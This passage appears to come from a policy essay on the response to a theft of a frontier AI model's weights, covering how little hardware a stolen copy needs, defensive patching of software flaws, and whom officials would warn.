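Cutting off the thief's access to computers would not do so either. Eight modern AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold a terabyte of weights, so one or two servers would be enough to run a copy. Export controls on chips could stop a foreign service from running thousands of copies at once, but not from running a single copy, which intelligence agencies would struggle to find.

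The most useful work in these three days would therefore be defensive. Someone has to use the developer's copy of the stolen model to find software flaws, then get them repaired before the thief exploits them. The developer's engineers know the model best, but many of them may lack the clearance to hear what the NSA has learned about the thief. Officials could give some of them temporary access to that intelligence, or have the NSA send the developer a list of likely targets without explaining how it knows. Either would be much faster if the government and the developer had agreed on it beforehand.

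Officials would also have to decide whom else to tell. A public warning would help hospitals and banks prepare, but it would confirm to other states and criminals that a copy exists. If told, allies could search their own networks, though some might complain that the US government had kept the model from them. If China were the suspect, a message through the new incident channel would reveal what American investigators knew. If the developer had signed the EU's code of practice, its first report to Brussels would be due two days after the 72 hours ended.
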